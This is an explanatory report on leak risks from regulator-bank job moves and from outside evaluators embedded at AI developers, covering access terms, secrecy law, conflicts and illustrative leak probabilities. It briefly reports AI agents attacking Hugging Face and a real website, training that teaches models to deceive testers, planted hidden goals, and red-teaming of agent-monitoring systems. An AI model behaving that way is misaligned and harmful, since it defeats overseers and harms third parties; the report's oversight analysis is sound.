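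### Do banks buy favours or knowledge?

Economists have studied moves between regulators and banks mainly to find out why banks hire former regulators. The "quid pro quo" explanation is that banks are paying for favours, such as lenient treatment from a regulator who hopes for a job. The "regulatory schooling" explanation is that banks are paying for knowledge of the rules, in which case regulators might prefer strict or complicated rules that make their knowledge more valuable.

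Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tested two explanations for why banks hire regulators' staff, using the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for US bank regulators. They reasoned that if banks reward leniency, fewer staff should leave for the private sector when enforcement is strict. If banks pay for knowledge of the rules, strict enforcement should lead more people to join the agencies to gain that knowledge, and more to leave for private-sector jobs that pay for it.

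They counted severe orders, such as orders to stop an unsafe practice, by each agency in each state and year. For moves into and out of regulation separately, they estimated an equation of roughly this form:

chance of moving = β × number of severe orders + the person's usual rate of moving + time trends

Ten additional orders were associated with a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in the chance of moving into regulation and 0.4 points in the chance of moving out. The average was about two orders, so ten more is a large increase. Both results fit the knowledge explanation better than the favours explanation.

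However, the result for people leaving is weak evidence against favours. A bank under a severe order has more to gain than usual from an employee with friends at the regulator, so it might hire former regulators for their contacts at those times. The data also include agency employees who never examined a bank, and count moves to any private employer, not just banks. Lucca, who worked at the New York Fed, and his colleagues called their own evidence "admittedly naïve" and did not claim to have settled the question.

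*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) used executives' careers from 2001 to 2015 to study firms that hired former regulators. When a financial firm announced such a hire, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry, which is $60 million for a firm worth $10 billion. Investors might have expected the hire to bring either favours or expertise.

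The changes after a hire fit the expertise explanation better. In the following quarter, the firm's share-price volatility, excluding movements shared with the market, fell by about 7.5 percent of its average level. The firm also relied less on borrowing. These effects did not appear when the new executive came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before and after a hire. But they could see only public enforcement, so they would have missed cases where an examiner was privately persuaded to drop a criticism.

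Later studies also give little support to the idea that regulators who move are lenient. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who moved between government and business issued more enforcement actions than those who did not. This does not show that the hope of a private job made them strict, because ambitious people may be both stricter and easier to employ. In *The revolving door*, legal scholar Wentong Zheng reported that a growing number of studies either had no conclusive evidence that industry captures regulators or found that these moves made regulators more aggressive.

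Brezis and Cariolle are more critical. They studied 20 of the biggest US banks and found that the top five were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly the influence built up on the job. They argue that this gives those banks more influence than their rivals and distorts the economy. A bank could therefore gain an unfair advantage from hiring regulators even if they had been strict in office.

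None of these studies measures leaks. They use data such as CVs, share prices and public enforcement records, which would not reveal an undiscovered leak. A study of executives would not have included Bansal, because he joined Goldman as an associate.

The studies also can't show whether a bank obtained its knowledge lawfully. Goldman hired Bansal because he knew how supervisors think, and he supplied it with a confidential examination method. To an outsider, Goldman would have looked like it was simply hiring an expert. An examiner who was tough on banks for years can still leak after leaving, so strictness in office is not much reassurance either.

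A better test would look for signs that firms were using confidential information. For example, researchers could check whether a firm, after hiring an examiner, becomes unusually good at timing merger applications around the unpublished ratings of banks the examiner oversaw. They would need the regulators' help, because the ratings are confidential.

### The arguments for and against movement

Sheila Bair, a former chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated, PBS reported. Critics like her worry that regulators will avoid offending a bank that might later offer them a well-paid job. *Conflicts of Interest and the Revolving Door* (2015), by the consumer group Public Citizen, treats such moves as a conflict of interest. The concern closest to the problem of leaks, according to critics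 described in Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, is that former regulators will use inside knowledge in their new jobs.

If Bair's ban covered only the banks that an examiner had personally overseen, Bansal could still have joined Goldman and asked Gross for documents. To keep him out, the ban would have had to cover every firm that the New York Fed supervised, which would have left former examiners with few jobs in banking.

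Defenders of staff movement between regulators and banks think that regulators need people who understand banks, and that fewer of them would apply if they could not return to banking. *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes this view, in which movement helps agencies attract more skilled staff. Amit Seru, one of Lucca's co-authors, told PBS that the media and policymakers wrongly assume that fixing the revolving door would make regulation work well.

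Regulators have trouble keeping staff. Lucca and colleagues estimated that 88 percent of those who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008. People with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. Lucca and colleagues warned that tighter restrictions, without other changes to what the job offers, could make it harder to attract and keep talented staff. They did not test a longer waiting period, which might persuade some examiners to stay.

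The debate over staff moving between regulators and banks is mostly about leniency and recruitment. The need for expertise is a good reason to let examiners change jobs, but it does not justify letting them discuss current examinations with their former colleagues.

### Leaks without a change of employer

Job changes explain only some of the Fed's leaks. Lacker was still president of the Richmond Fed when he took the call from Medley's analyst, Thompson still worked there when he made his trades, and Rogers was still at the Board during his alleged dealings with Chinese intelligence. The Fed released minutes early in 2013 by mistake. Two Board employees set off large numbers of alerts shortly before leaving, but one retired, and there is no public evidence that the other joined a bank.

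The Goldman leak is therefore the only one of these cases in which a bank hired an examiner and then received secrets from that examiner. Such leaks may be more common than these cases suggest, because colleagues who benefit from a former examiner's secrets have little reason to report the leak.

Even in the Goldman case, restrictions on departing staff could have applied only to Bansal. Gross worked at the New York Fed throughout the leak, so a longer waiting period for former examiners would not have limited his access to the files.

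## What can outside inspectors see at AI developers, and what binds them to secrecy?

Outside evaluators began working inside a leading AI developer in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access close to that of its own staff. A month later OpenAI announced narrower terms for METR and three other organisations. These evaluators can see unreleased models, records of how the companies train them, and evidence of safety problems. They are bound to secrecy mainly by their contracts, whereas officials who leak such secrets may face prosecution. No leak by an embedded evaluator had become public by early December 2026, when most of the arrangements were only weeks old.

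### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test models that developers choose to share, sometimes before release, but cannot force a developer to share one. AISI looks at whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or break into computers, how it affects the people who use it, and what it might do when acting on its own. AISI's testers can therefore learn about dangerous abilities before the public does, but they mostly work from outside the company.

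In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the US government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots. It can demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

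The Act mentions access through software interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, draft rules of April 2026 also listed the model's weights, the computers it runs on, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a full copy of them can run the model. Under the draft, EU officials could have seen more than any private evaluator now does. There is no public sign that the AI Office has yet used its powers to evaluate a model.

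### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to letting them in. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

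Anthropic announced its first embedded team, six staff from METR, on 15 October. They got company laptops, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic encouraged its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. It compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of a TechCrunch story.

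METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR can tell the public that it removed something and whether it thought the removal was justified.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators. METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information than SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit in the bottom tier, and can publish without permission. SecureBio does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them. The update also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

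METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and lists some of the unpublished evidence behind it, including internal tests of how well models do AI research, a survey of how staff use the models, and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic had already shared some of this evidence with METR during other projects.

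### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November:

| Evaluator | What it will assess | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, flagged behaviour, some researchers |
| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Saved copies of the model from during training, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
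| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and transcripts of earlier tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Internal models and systems |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. OpenAI described METR's two assessments as things it "intends" to do, so they may not have started yet.

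Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to that, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the programme but argued that it did not meet the pledge. OpenAI vets the participating Transluce staff and decides whether they get any access beyond what was agreed.

Inspectors are also limited in whom they can talk to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that no standards for this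 kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

Critics object to these limits because employees often know about problems that an outsider would not think to look for. The limits also reduce the number of secrets an evaluator learns by chance. At Anthropic, METR's staff can have the casual conversations that OpenAI's terms discourage, so they will probably learn more, including things they don't need to know.

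Even a short visit can give inspectors access to a lot of material. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit work on site for six days in total. They had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### Auditors under the White House accord and Illinois law

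On 29 September six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an external auditor and have a board committee review compliance.

On 3 December the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and would aim to hold the first board committee meetings by 31 January 2027 (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These milestones don't set a minimum level of access for the auditors. OpenAI has said that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). A company might therefore count an arrangement it already has toward its commitments.

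An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits of large AI developers starting in 2028, so no auditor has yet gained access under it. After an unwelcome report, a developer could not avoid further audits by declining to renew, as it can under a voluntary arrangement.

Congress could still stop the Illinois audits before they begin. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring independent evaluations, according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, a commentary from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin strongly criticises the bill and thinks it would undo most of the Illinois, California and New York laws on advanced AI.

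### What an evaluator could learn

The current arrangements expose some kinds of secret much more than others:

| Secret | Who might want it | How exposed it is now |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A rival or foreign government that wants to run the model without paying to train it | Probably little: no published terms let an evaluator take a copy away |
| Training methods | A rival that wants to skip expensive experiments | Considerably, at both companies |
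| Unreleased capabilities | Rivals, investors and hackers | Considerably: both companies give evaluators early access to models |
| Security weaknesses | Hackers and foreign intelligence services | Somewhat: METR has looked for them at Anthropic |
| Unfavourable safety findings | Journalists, regulators, people suing the company, rivals | Heavily: finding them is the purpose of the work |

An evaluator can do a lot without holding a model's weights. METR's access at OpenAI includes "sampling" saved copies of a model, which means sending them prompts and reading the replies while the files stay on OpenAI's machines. Goodfire needs to look inside the models, but it can also do that on the company's machines. It is less clear from the public descriptions whether METR's staff at Anthropic can open weight files, since access like that of a risk assessment team would not necessarily include them.

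Training methods are easier to leak. OpenAI said evaluators would receive some source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo's access includes records of how OpenAI intervened in training. An evaluator could remember that a certain technique worked, or that an expensive one failed, and explain it to a rival in a few sentences.

Evaluators have also found security weaknesses. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, with the company's permission, and had found several new vulnerabilities. Until Anthropic fixed them, that person had information that would have been useful to an intruder.

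Evaluators may also know about safety problems they cannot publish. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from its report. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

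Under these rules, the evaluators hold information that outsiders want. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging about 80 incidents in which the company lost control of its AI, and lawyers on either side would be interested in what an embedded evaluator had seen. An evaluator who finds something alarming in an internal model has one authorised way to report it. Transluce gives its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

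### What the law and the contracts forbid

CAISI's staff are federal employees, so the criminal statutes that protect bank examination reports also apply to them. The Trade Secrets Act suits this work well, because an AI company's training methods are plainly business secrets. But the Act punishes a person who discloses them while "being an officer or employee", which leaves some doubt about whether it covers someone who discloses them after leaving the job.

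Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes damaging disclosures a crime in fields such as security and defence. It might cover a finding about how a model helps with cyberattacks, but probably not an ordinary commercial secret.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying the Act, to protect trade secrets and source code. This covers the AI Office's own officials and the outside experts it appoints. A separate duty of secrecy in the EU treaties continues to bind officials after they leave. Article 78 does not itself make a leak a crime, so an official who broke it would mainly face disciplinary action.

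Private evaluators are bound to secrecy by the agreements they sign. A developer can sue an evaluator that breaks a confidentiality agreement, and it can also end the evaluator's access. Losing access is probably the stronger threat to a small nonprofit, because its work depends on companies letting it back in. That threat also gives the nonprofit a reason to soften its reports. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the evaluators' own standards cannot deal with this pressure.

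Inspectors are bound by criminal law as well as by contract. In the US, stealing a trade secret for the economic benefit of anyone but its owner, knowing that the theft will injure the owner, is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. An evaluator who sold a training method to a rival could be prosecuted, but one who talked carelessly at a conference probably could not. The law also gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime.

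### Shares, conflicts and later jobs

Under a criminal statute, federal employees may not work on a matter that affects a company if they are negotiating for a job there or if they or their spouse own shares in it, with some exceptions for small holdings. After leaving government, they may never represent anyone before it on a matter that involved specific parties and that they worked on personally and substantially. Most of them can still immediately take a job with a developer whose models they tested, as long as they don't represent it before the government on those matters.

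For two years after leaving, EU officials must report any new job to their institution. If the job is related to their last three years of work there and conflicts with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. British civil servants may also need approval for some outside jobs.

The private rules are newer and looser. Anthropic's update stated that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture would struggle to meet the last condition because it formed a large partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring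 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to business customers.

The forum has also published a longer standard called AEF-1, which Transluce has promised to use in its report on OpenAI. It includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also works for the developer or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman points out that this question misses people who recently left the developer or consulted for it, or who have a job offer from it. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

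Bak-Coleman also notes that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but does not expressly forbid the competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now going to study OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire will see the secrets of a company that competes directly with one of its investors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

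OpenAI's rules may be stricter about inspectors' later jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" and conflict disclosures among its protocols. Transluce's summary of its own terms includes screening for conflicts of interest but no restriction on its staff's later jobs.

### People who have changed sides

Several people have worked for both developers and evaluators. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to a METR report that assessed OpenAI, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could manipulate people, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that tested one of the models he had worked on. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

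People have also moved between AI developers and government. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after leaving the government.

Kelly, like Bansal, moved from an examining body to a company it examines, but nobody has suggested that she misused confidential information. Most of the other moves went the opposite way. A former OpenAI employee at METR may remember OpenAI's secrets while METR is working inside Anthropic. METR will also have staff with access to both companies' systems, so information could pass between the rivals without anyone changing jobs.

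The case most relevant to later employment is METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, during which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR seems to have been open about it. But a Reserve Bank examiner in the same position could not have worked on the matter.

Bak-Coleman chose his examples to illustrate gaps in the rules, and his main concern is biased findings, not leaks. His examples show that these moves happen, but not how common they are. AI evaluation is a young field that needs people who understand the largest models, and few people have gained that understanding outside the companies that build them.

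### Has an evaluator leaked?

No public report describes an embedded evaluator or a government tester leaking a developer's secrets. The nearest case involved a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, before its release. In November 2024 they put up a web page that let anyone use it, to protest what they saw as unpaid work for the company. They wanted the leak to be noticed, and they did not release the model's weights. OpenAI suspended access within about three hours.

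The lack of other cases is mildly reassuring about leaks to the press, because outside researchers tested unreleased models for several years before the new programmes began, and a journalist who received a striking secret would usually have published it. A private tip to a rival or an investor would be much harder to detect. A developer that discovered one might prefer to end the contract quietly, to avoid embarrassing itself and alerting other buyers.

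The embedded arrangements are also too new to have produced much evidence about leaks. By early December, METR's six staff had been inside Anthropic for about seven weeks, or roughly 0.8 person-years in total. Even if evaluators leaked at the alarming rate of one leak per ten people per year, the chance of any leak in that time would be only about 8 percent, and the public might not hear of it for years.

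## How far does the risk seen at the Fed apply to AI inspectors?

Most of the ways Fed secrets leaked could also occur at an AI developer. The closest match is the Goldman case, in which Bansal brought Goldman, his new employer, documents about a third firm, Bank A. An inspector who has worked at two competing developers could similarly pass one's secrets to the other. Inspectors are still probably a smaller source of leaks than the developers' own employees, who far outnumber them.

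### Four hypothetical leaks

The four main examples below are invented. Each moves a route from one of the Fed cases to an AI developer.

An evaluator could spend four months inside one developer and then join a rival. If the rival's training runs kept failing, she could message a former teammate who still works inside the first developer and ask whether its researchers had the same trouble. He might reply that they did and gave up on the method. Bansal used his friend Gross in the same way, but Gross had to send files because an examination framework is too long to recite from memory. The teammate's answer is one sentence, which he could pass on in conversation.

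An analyst who sells research to investors could phone an official at a government testing institute and mention, as if everyone knew, that a model due next month had failed a safety test. If the official let the remark pass, she would be more confident of the rumour, as Medley's analyst may have been after her call with Lacker, and she could tell her clients to expect a delay. The clients would find this harder to trade on than news from the Fed, because they could only guess how a delay would affect, say, a chip maker's shares. The temptation to trade on such leaks will grow if the developers sell their own shares to the public, possibly at trillion-dollar valuations, a prospect that Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes.

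An evaluator in the last week of a placement might copy thousands of test transcripts to a personal account for use in a research paper, including some that contain ways around the model's safeguards. If monitoring software flagged the copying, someone would have to decide whether it was routine. In the 2022 case at the Fed's Board, the departing employee's own division made that decision. A developer would have less reason to be lenient, because the evaluator is an outsider. It could also examine the evaluator's computer, at least when evaluators work on the developer's equipment, as Transluce's staff will at OpenAI. But a developer might be too harsh, and treat ordinary note-taking as a breach because it dislikes the evaluator's report.

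A foreign intelligence officer posing as a professor could invite a part-time adviser to an AI evaluator to give paid lectures abroad, then move from questions about published research to questions about unreleased models. Prosecutors described a similar approach to Rogers. An adviser to a small nonprofit may have no training in how to recognise such an approach, and most of the Board's staff have none either. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) rates threats to outside testing by the attacker's resources and by how deliberate the attack is, and puts state espionage at the top of both scales.

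The list also includes accidents, which are comparable to the Board emailing the minutes too early in 2013. An evaluator might store login details in an unsecured place, or a wrong setting in a testing system shared by several teams might let one team see another's data.

### Few employers, high pay and short secrets

Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so an evaluator who wants a job building them has to join a company they inspected or one of its direct rivals. A bank examiner, by contrast, can choose among thousands of banks, most of which do not compete closely with the ones they examined. The AI companies also work on nearly the same technical problems, so what an evaluator learned at one is likely to be useful at another.

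Most evaluators are nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, and they compete for staff with some of the best-funded companies in the world. High pay at those companies makes staff more likely to move there, and a recruit on a large salary may want to prove their worth quickly, as Bansal did at Goldman. But a well-paid recruit also has more to lose by leaking, and one whose skills are in demand at several companies has little need to offer stolen secrets. It is therefore easier to predict that many staff will move than that many of those who move will leak.

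Many AI secrets, such as which training techniques failed, are also short enough to say aloud. Bank A's management rating was that short, but most of what Bansal obtained was longer and came on paper or by email.

### Small teams and limited access

METR has six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research planned a team of the same size for OpenAI. Fed staff contacted about 300 people in the review of the Medley leak. If a finding that only six evaluators know about reaches a newspaper, an investigator has only six people to interview, and all six would know this before leaking. Small teams give less protection to training methods, because the developer's own researchers also know those methods and any researcher could be the source.

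Developers can also withhold a model's weights from inspectors. Tlaie and Farrell distinguish full access from access that lets evaluators run any test they like on a model but not copy it. Bank examiners have no real equivalent, because they have to read a bank's papers to judge them.

Denying inspectors any access to the weights would make it harder for them to find problems in a model. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and the training data, and a team that could only question the model failed. Auditors might do as well, though, if the weights stayed on the developer's machines.

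Tlaie and Farrell considered inspections on the developer's premises the most secure format. In 2025 they thought that compulsory on-site inspections would have to wait for an international body, and they suggested voluntary ones in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to host evaluators voluntarily. Working on site makes it harder for evaluators to remove files, but they can still disclose what they remember.

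Some secrets are hard to withhold from inspectors without weakening the inspection. A person who knew about past dealings with the developers told Reuters that the information developers most want to protect can overlap with what is needed to judge a model's risk. For example, if a training method happens to teach models to hide their mistakes, an inspector would need to know its details, which would also be valuable to a rival.

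Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving evaluators access equivalent to an employee's, on the grounds that problems like the Hugging Face attack arise well before a model is finished. If developers grant this access, evaluators will probably find more problems, but they will also know more secrets.

### From one developer to another

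In the AI equivalent of Bansal's leak, one developer would learn a rival's secrets through an inspector who knows both companies. The harm to the rival could be more direct than in the Goldman case, because Goldman wanted Bank A's business, whereas the developer would want to overtake its rival.

Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One idea under discussion was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters cited unnamed people familiar with the talks, who described a fear rather than a known leak.

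An inspector could also give away a secret without meaning to. Suppose she discovers at developer B that a certain kind of training makes models deceive their testers. A month later, at developer A, she asks whether anyone has checked for this. Researchers there can infer from her question that a rival has tried the method, and roughly what went wrong.

The question is also a good one and might prevent an accident. Inspectors who visit several companies are useful partly because they carry lessons from one to the next, as bank examiners do after seeing many banks manage the same risk. A secrecy rule that banned all such questions would remove much of this benefit, but one that allowed them all would let some valuable secrets pass between companies.

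Developer B might never find out that its idea had leaked. Researchers at competing companies can reach the same idea independently, so a rival's sudden change of method is only weak evidence of a leak. The file that exposed Bansal was much easier to recognise as someone else's property than an idea would be.

A developer could acquire a whole team's knowledge by buying the evaluator. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the sale had gone ahead, Goodfire's researchers would have brought anything they knew about other companies' models to OpenAI. A rule about when individual inspectors may change jobs might not cover the sale of their employer.

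A shared evaluator's mistakes can also affect several customers. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, traced incidents its customers disclosed in 2026 to a single flawed test scenario. In one incident, a model attacked a real website because its test environment, which should have been isolated, was connected to the internet. Nobody has reported that one customer's secrets reached another, but a similar fault in how an evaluator stores its files could expose the secrets of every developer it works for.

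### How long the secrets stay valuable

Some technical knowledge about AI quickly goes out of date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If other developers can catch up that fast, much of what an inspector remembers about training a leading model may be of little use a year later.

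However, Epoch AI's estimate is about what the models can do, while an inspector's secrets are often about how a developer built them. A rival may reach the same ability by a more expensive method, and learning the original one would still save it money. The estimate is also an average for whole models, and a single good idea could stay secret for much longer.

If a training secret lost half its value every four months, a rate chosen only for illustration, the secrets an inspector remembered a year after leaving would be worth one-eighth of what they were worth on the inspector's last day. But a friend who still worked inside the developer could supply new secrets at full value, much as Bansal got early news of Bank A's rating months after he left the New York Fed.

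Model weights need not follow this pattern. A thief gains less from a stolen model once an equally capable open one is available. But the thief can also use the weights to search for weaknesses in the developer's product, which remains useful for as long as the product is in service. The thief can also try to remove safeguards that the developer enforces on its own service, which remains useful until some open model can do the same dangerous things.

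A security flaw is valuable until someone repairs it, which might take a day or a year, and nearly worthless afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish it. This is sensible because an early report could help attackers, but in the meantime the assessors know about flaws that someone could still exploit.

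An unfavourable safety finding can even become more valuable over time. A warning that seemed minor when an evaluator wrote it may become important evidence if the model later causes harm and someone sues.

The Fed's secrets about interest rates lose most of their value on dates that the committee sets in advance. It is harder to predict when an AI secret will lose its value, because that depends on what rivals discover and how quickly engineers fix problems.

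### An illustration with invented rates

Nobody has measured how often AI inspectors leak, so every rate in this example is invented. The example illustrates how the risk grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each of n people has a chance p of leaking in a given year, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose there are 20 inspectors and each has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.995 to the 20th power, or about 90.5 percent, so the chance of at least one leak is about 9.5 percent.

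Onward sharing of the inspectors' findings with other agencies, legislatures and governments adds to the risk. If 200 people receive the findings and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year rises to about 26 percent (1 − 0.995²⁰ × 0.999²⁰⁰). Each recipient is one-fifth as likely to leak as an inspector, but there are ten times as many recipients, so on average they would cause two of every three leaks.

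The result depends heavily on the number of recipients:

| People who receive the findings | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 percent |
| 50 | 14 percent |
| 200 | 26 percent |
| 1,000 | 67 percent |

Two hundred is not an extravagant number. The Board's mistaken email of 2013 reached 154 people in one go.

The formula assumes that people leak independently of one another, which is probably not quite true. Gross leaked because Bansal asked him to, and a single hacked mailbox could expose a whole committee's papers. If each person's own chance of leaking stays the same, such clustering means fewer years with leaks, but more leaks in those years. In the extreme case where all 20 inspectors either leak together or stay silent together, the chance of a leak in a given year is 0.5 percent instead of 9.5 percent.

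The formula also treats all leaks as equally serious, but an official who has read a two-page summary can reveal much less than an inspector who has spent months with the training records.

### Are the developers' own employees a bigger risk?

One objection to worrying about inspectors is that developers have far more employees, many of whom know the company's methods in greater detail. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 employees and 20 inspectors have access to a developer's secrets, and that each person has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking in a year. The employees would cause an average of ten leaks a year, and the inspectors an average of one every ten years. Engineers also take years of experience with them when they move between developers.

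In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what a spokesperson described as violations of its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information, CNBC reported. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and he worried that this fear would lead OpenAI to cut corners on safety. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, strict enforcement against leaks can discourage the conversations that make inspectors useful.

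People who worry about inspectors can reply that each inspector may see several firms. An employee usually has recent secrets from one company, while an inspector who has visited three can compare all three. The inspector may know which has the weakest security, or which has abandoned a method that the other two are still paying to develop. A foreign government or an investor would value that comparison, which few employees could supply.

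This reply does not change the totals much. Suppose the 20 inspectors cover three developers with 2,000 employees each, and every leak by an inspector exposes all three. Inspectors would then expose each developer 0.3 times a year on average, and its employees would do so 30 times. Inspectors would have to be 100 times as likely to leak as employees for the two risks to be equal. For ordinary training secrets, then, admitting inspectors probably adds little to the risk developers already run.

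The case for special care with inspectors rests more on how developers would respond to a leak. A developer still needs employees after one of them leaks, but it can stop admitting inspectors as long as inspections are voluntary. According to Reuters, the nonprofits that investigated the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report. After a single proven leak by an inspector, evaluators could therefore lose access to several companies, including some whose secrets had never leaked.

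## Which safeguards would reduce leaks by AI inspectors, and what would they cost?

Checking files before inspectors transfer them out, and penalising a developer that uses a rival's leaked secrets, would probably prevent more leaks than a long ban on changing jobs. No safeguard can reliably stop an inspector from passing on a short secret in conversation. Rules strict enough to make this difficult could also stop an inspector from reporting a danger.

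In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues compare many of these safeguards with rules for auditors, banks and nuclear plants. They support embedding inspectors and think developers can manage the risk to their trade secrets. Most of the safeguards have little or no track record at AI developers, so the Fed cases are often the best evidence on whether they would work.

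### Waiting periods and recusal

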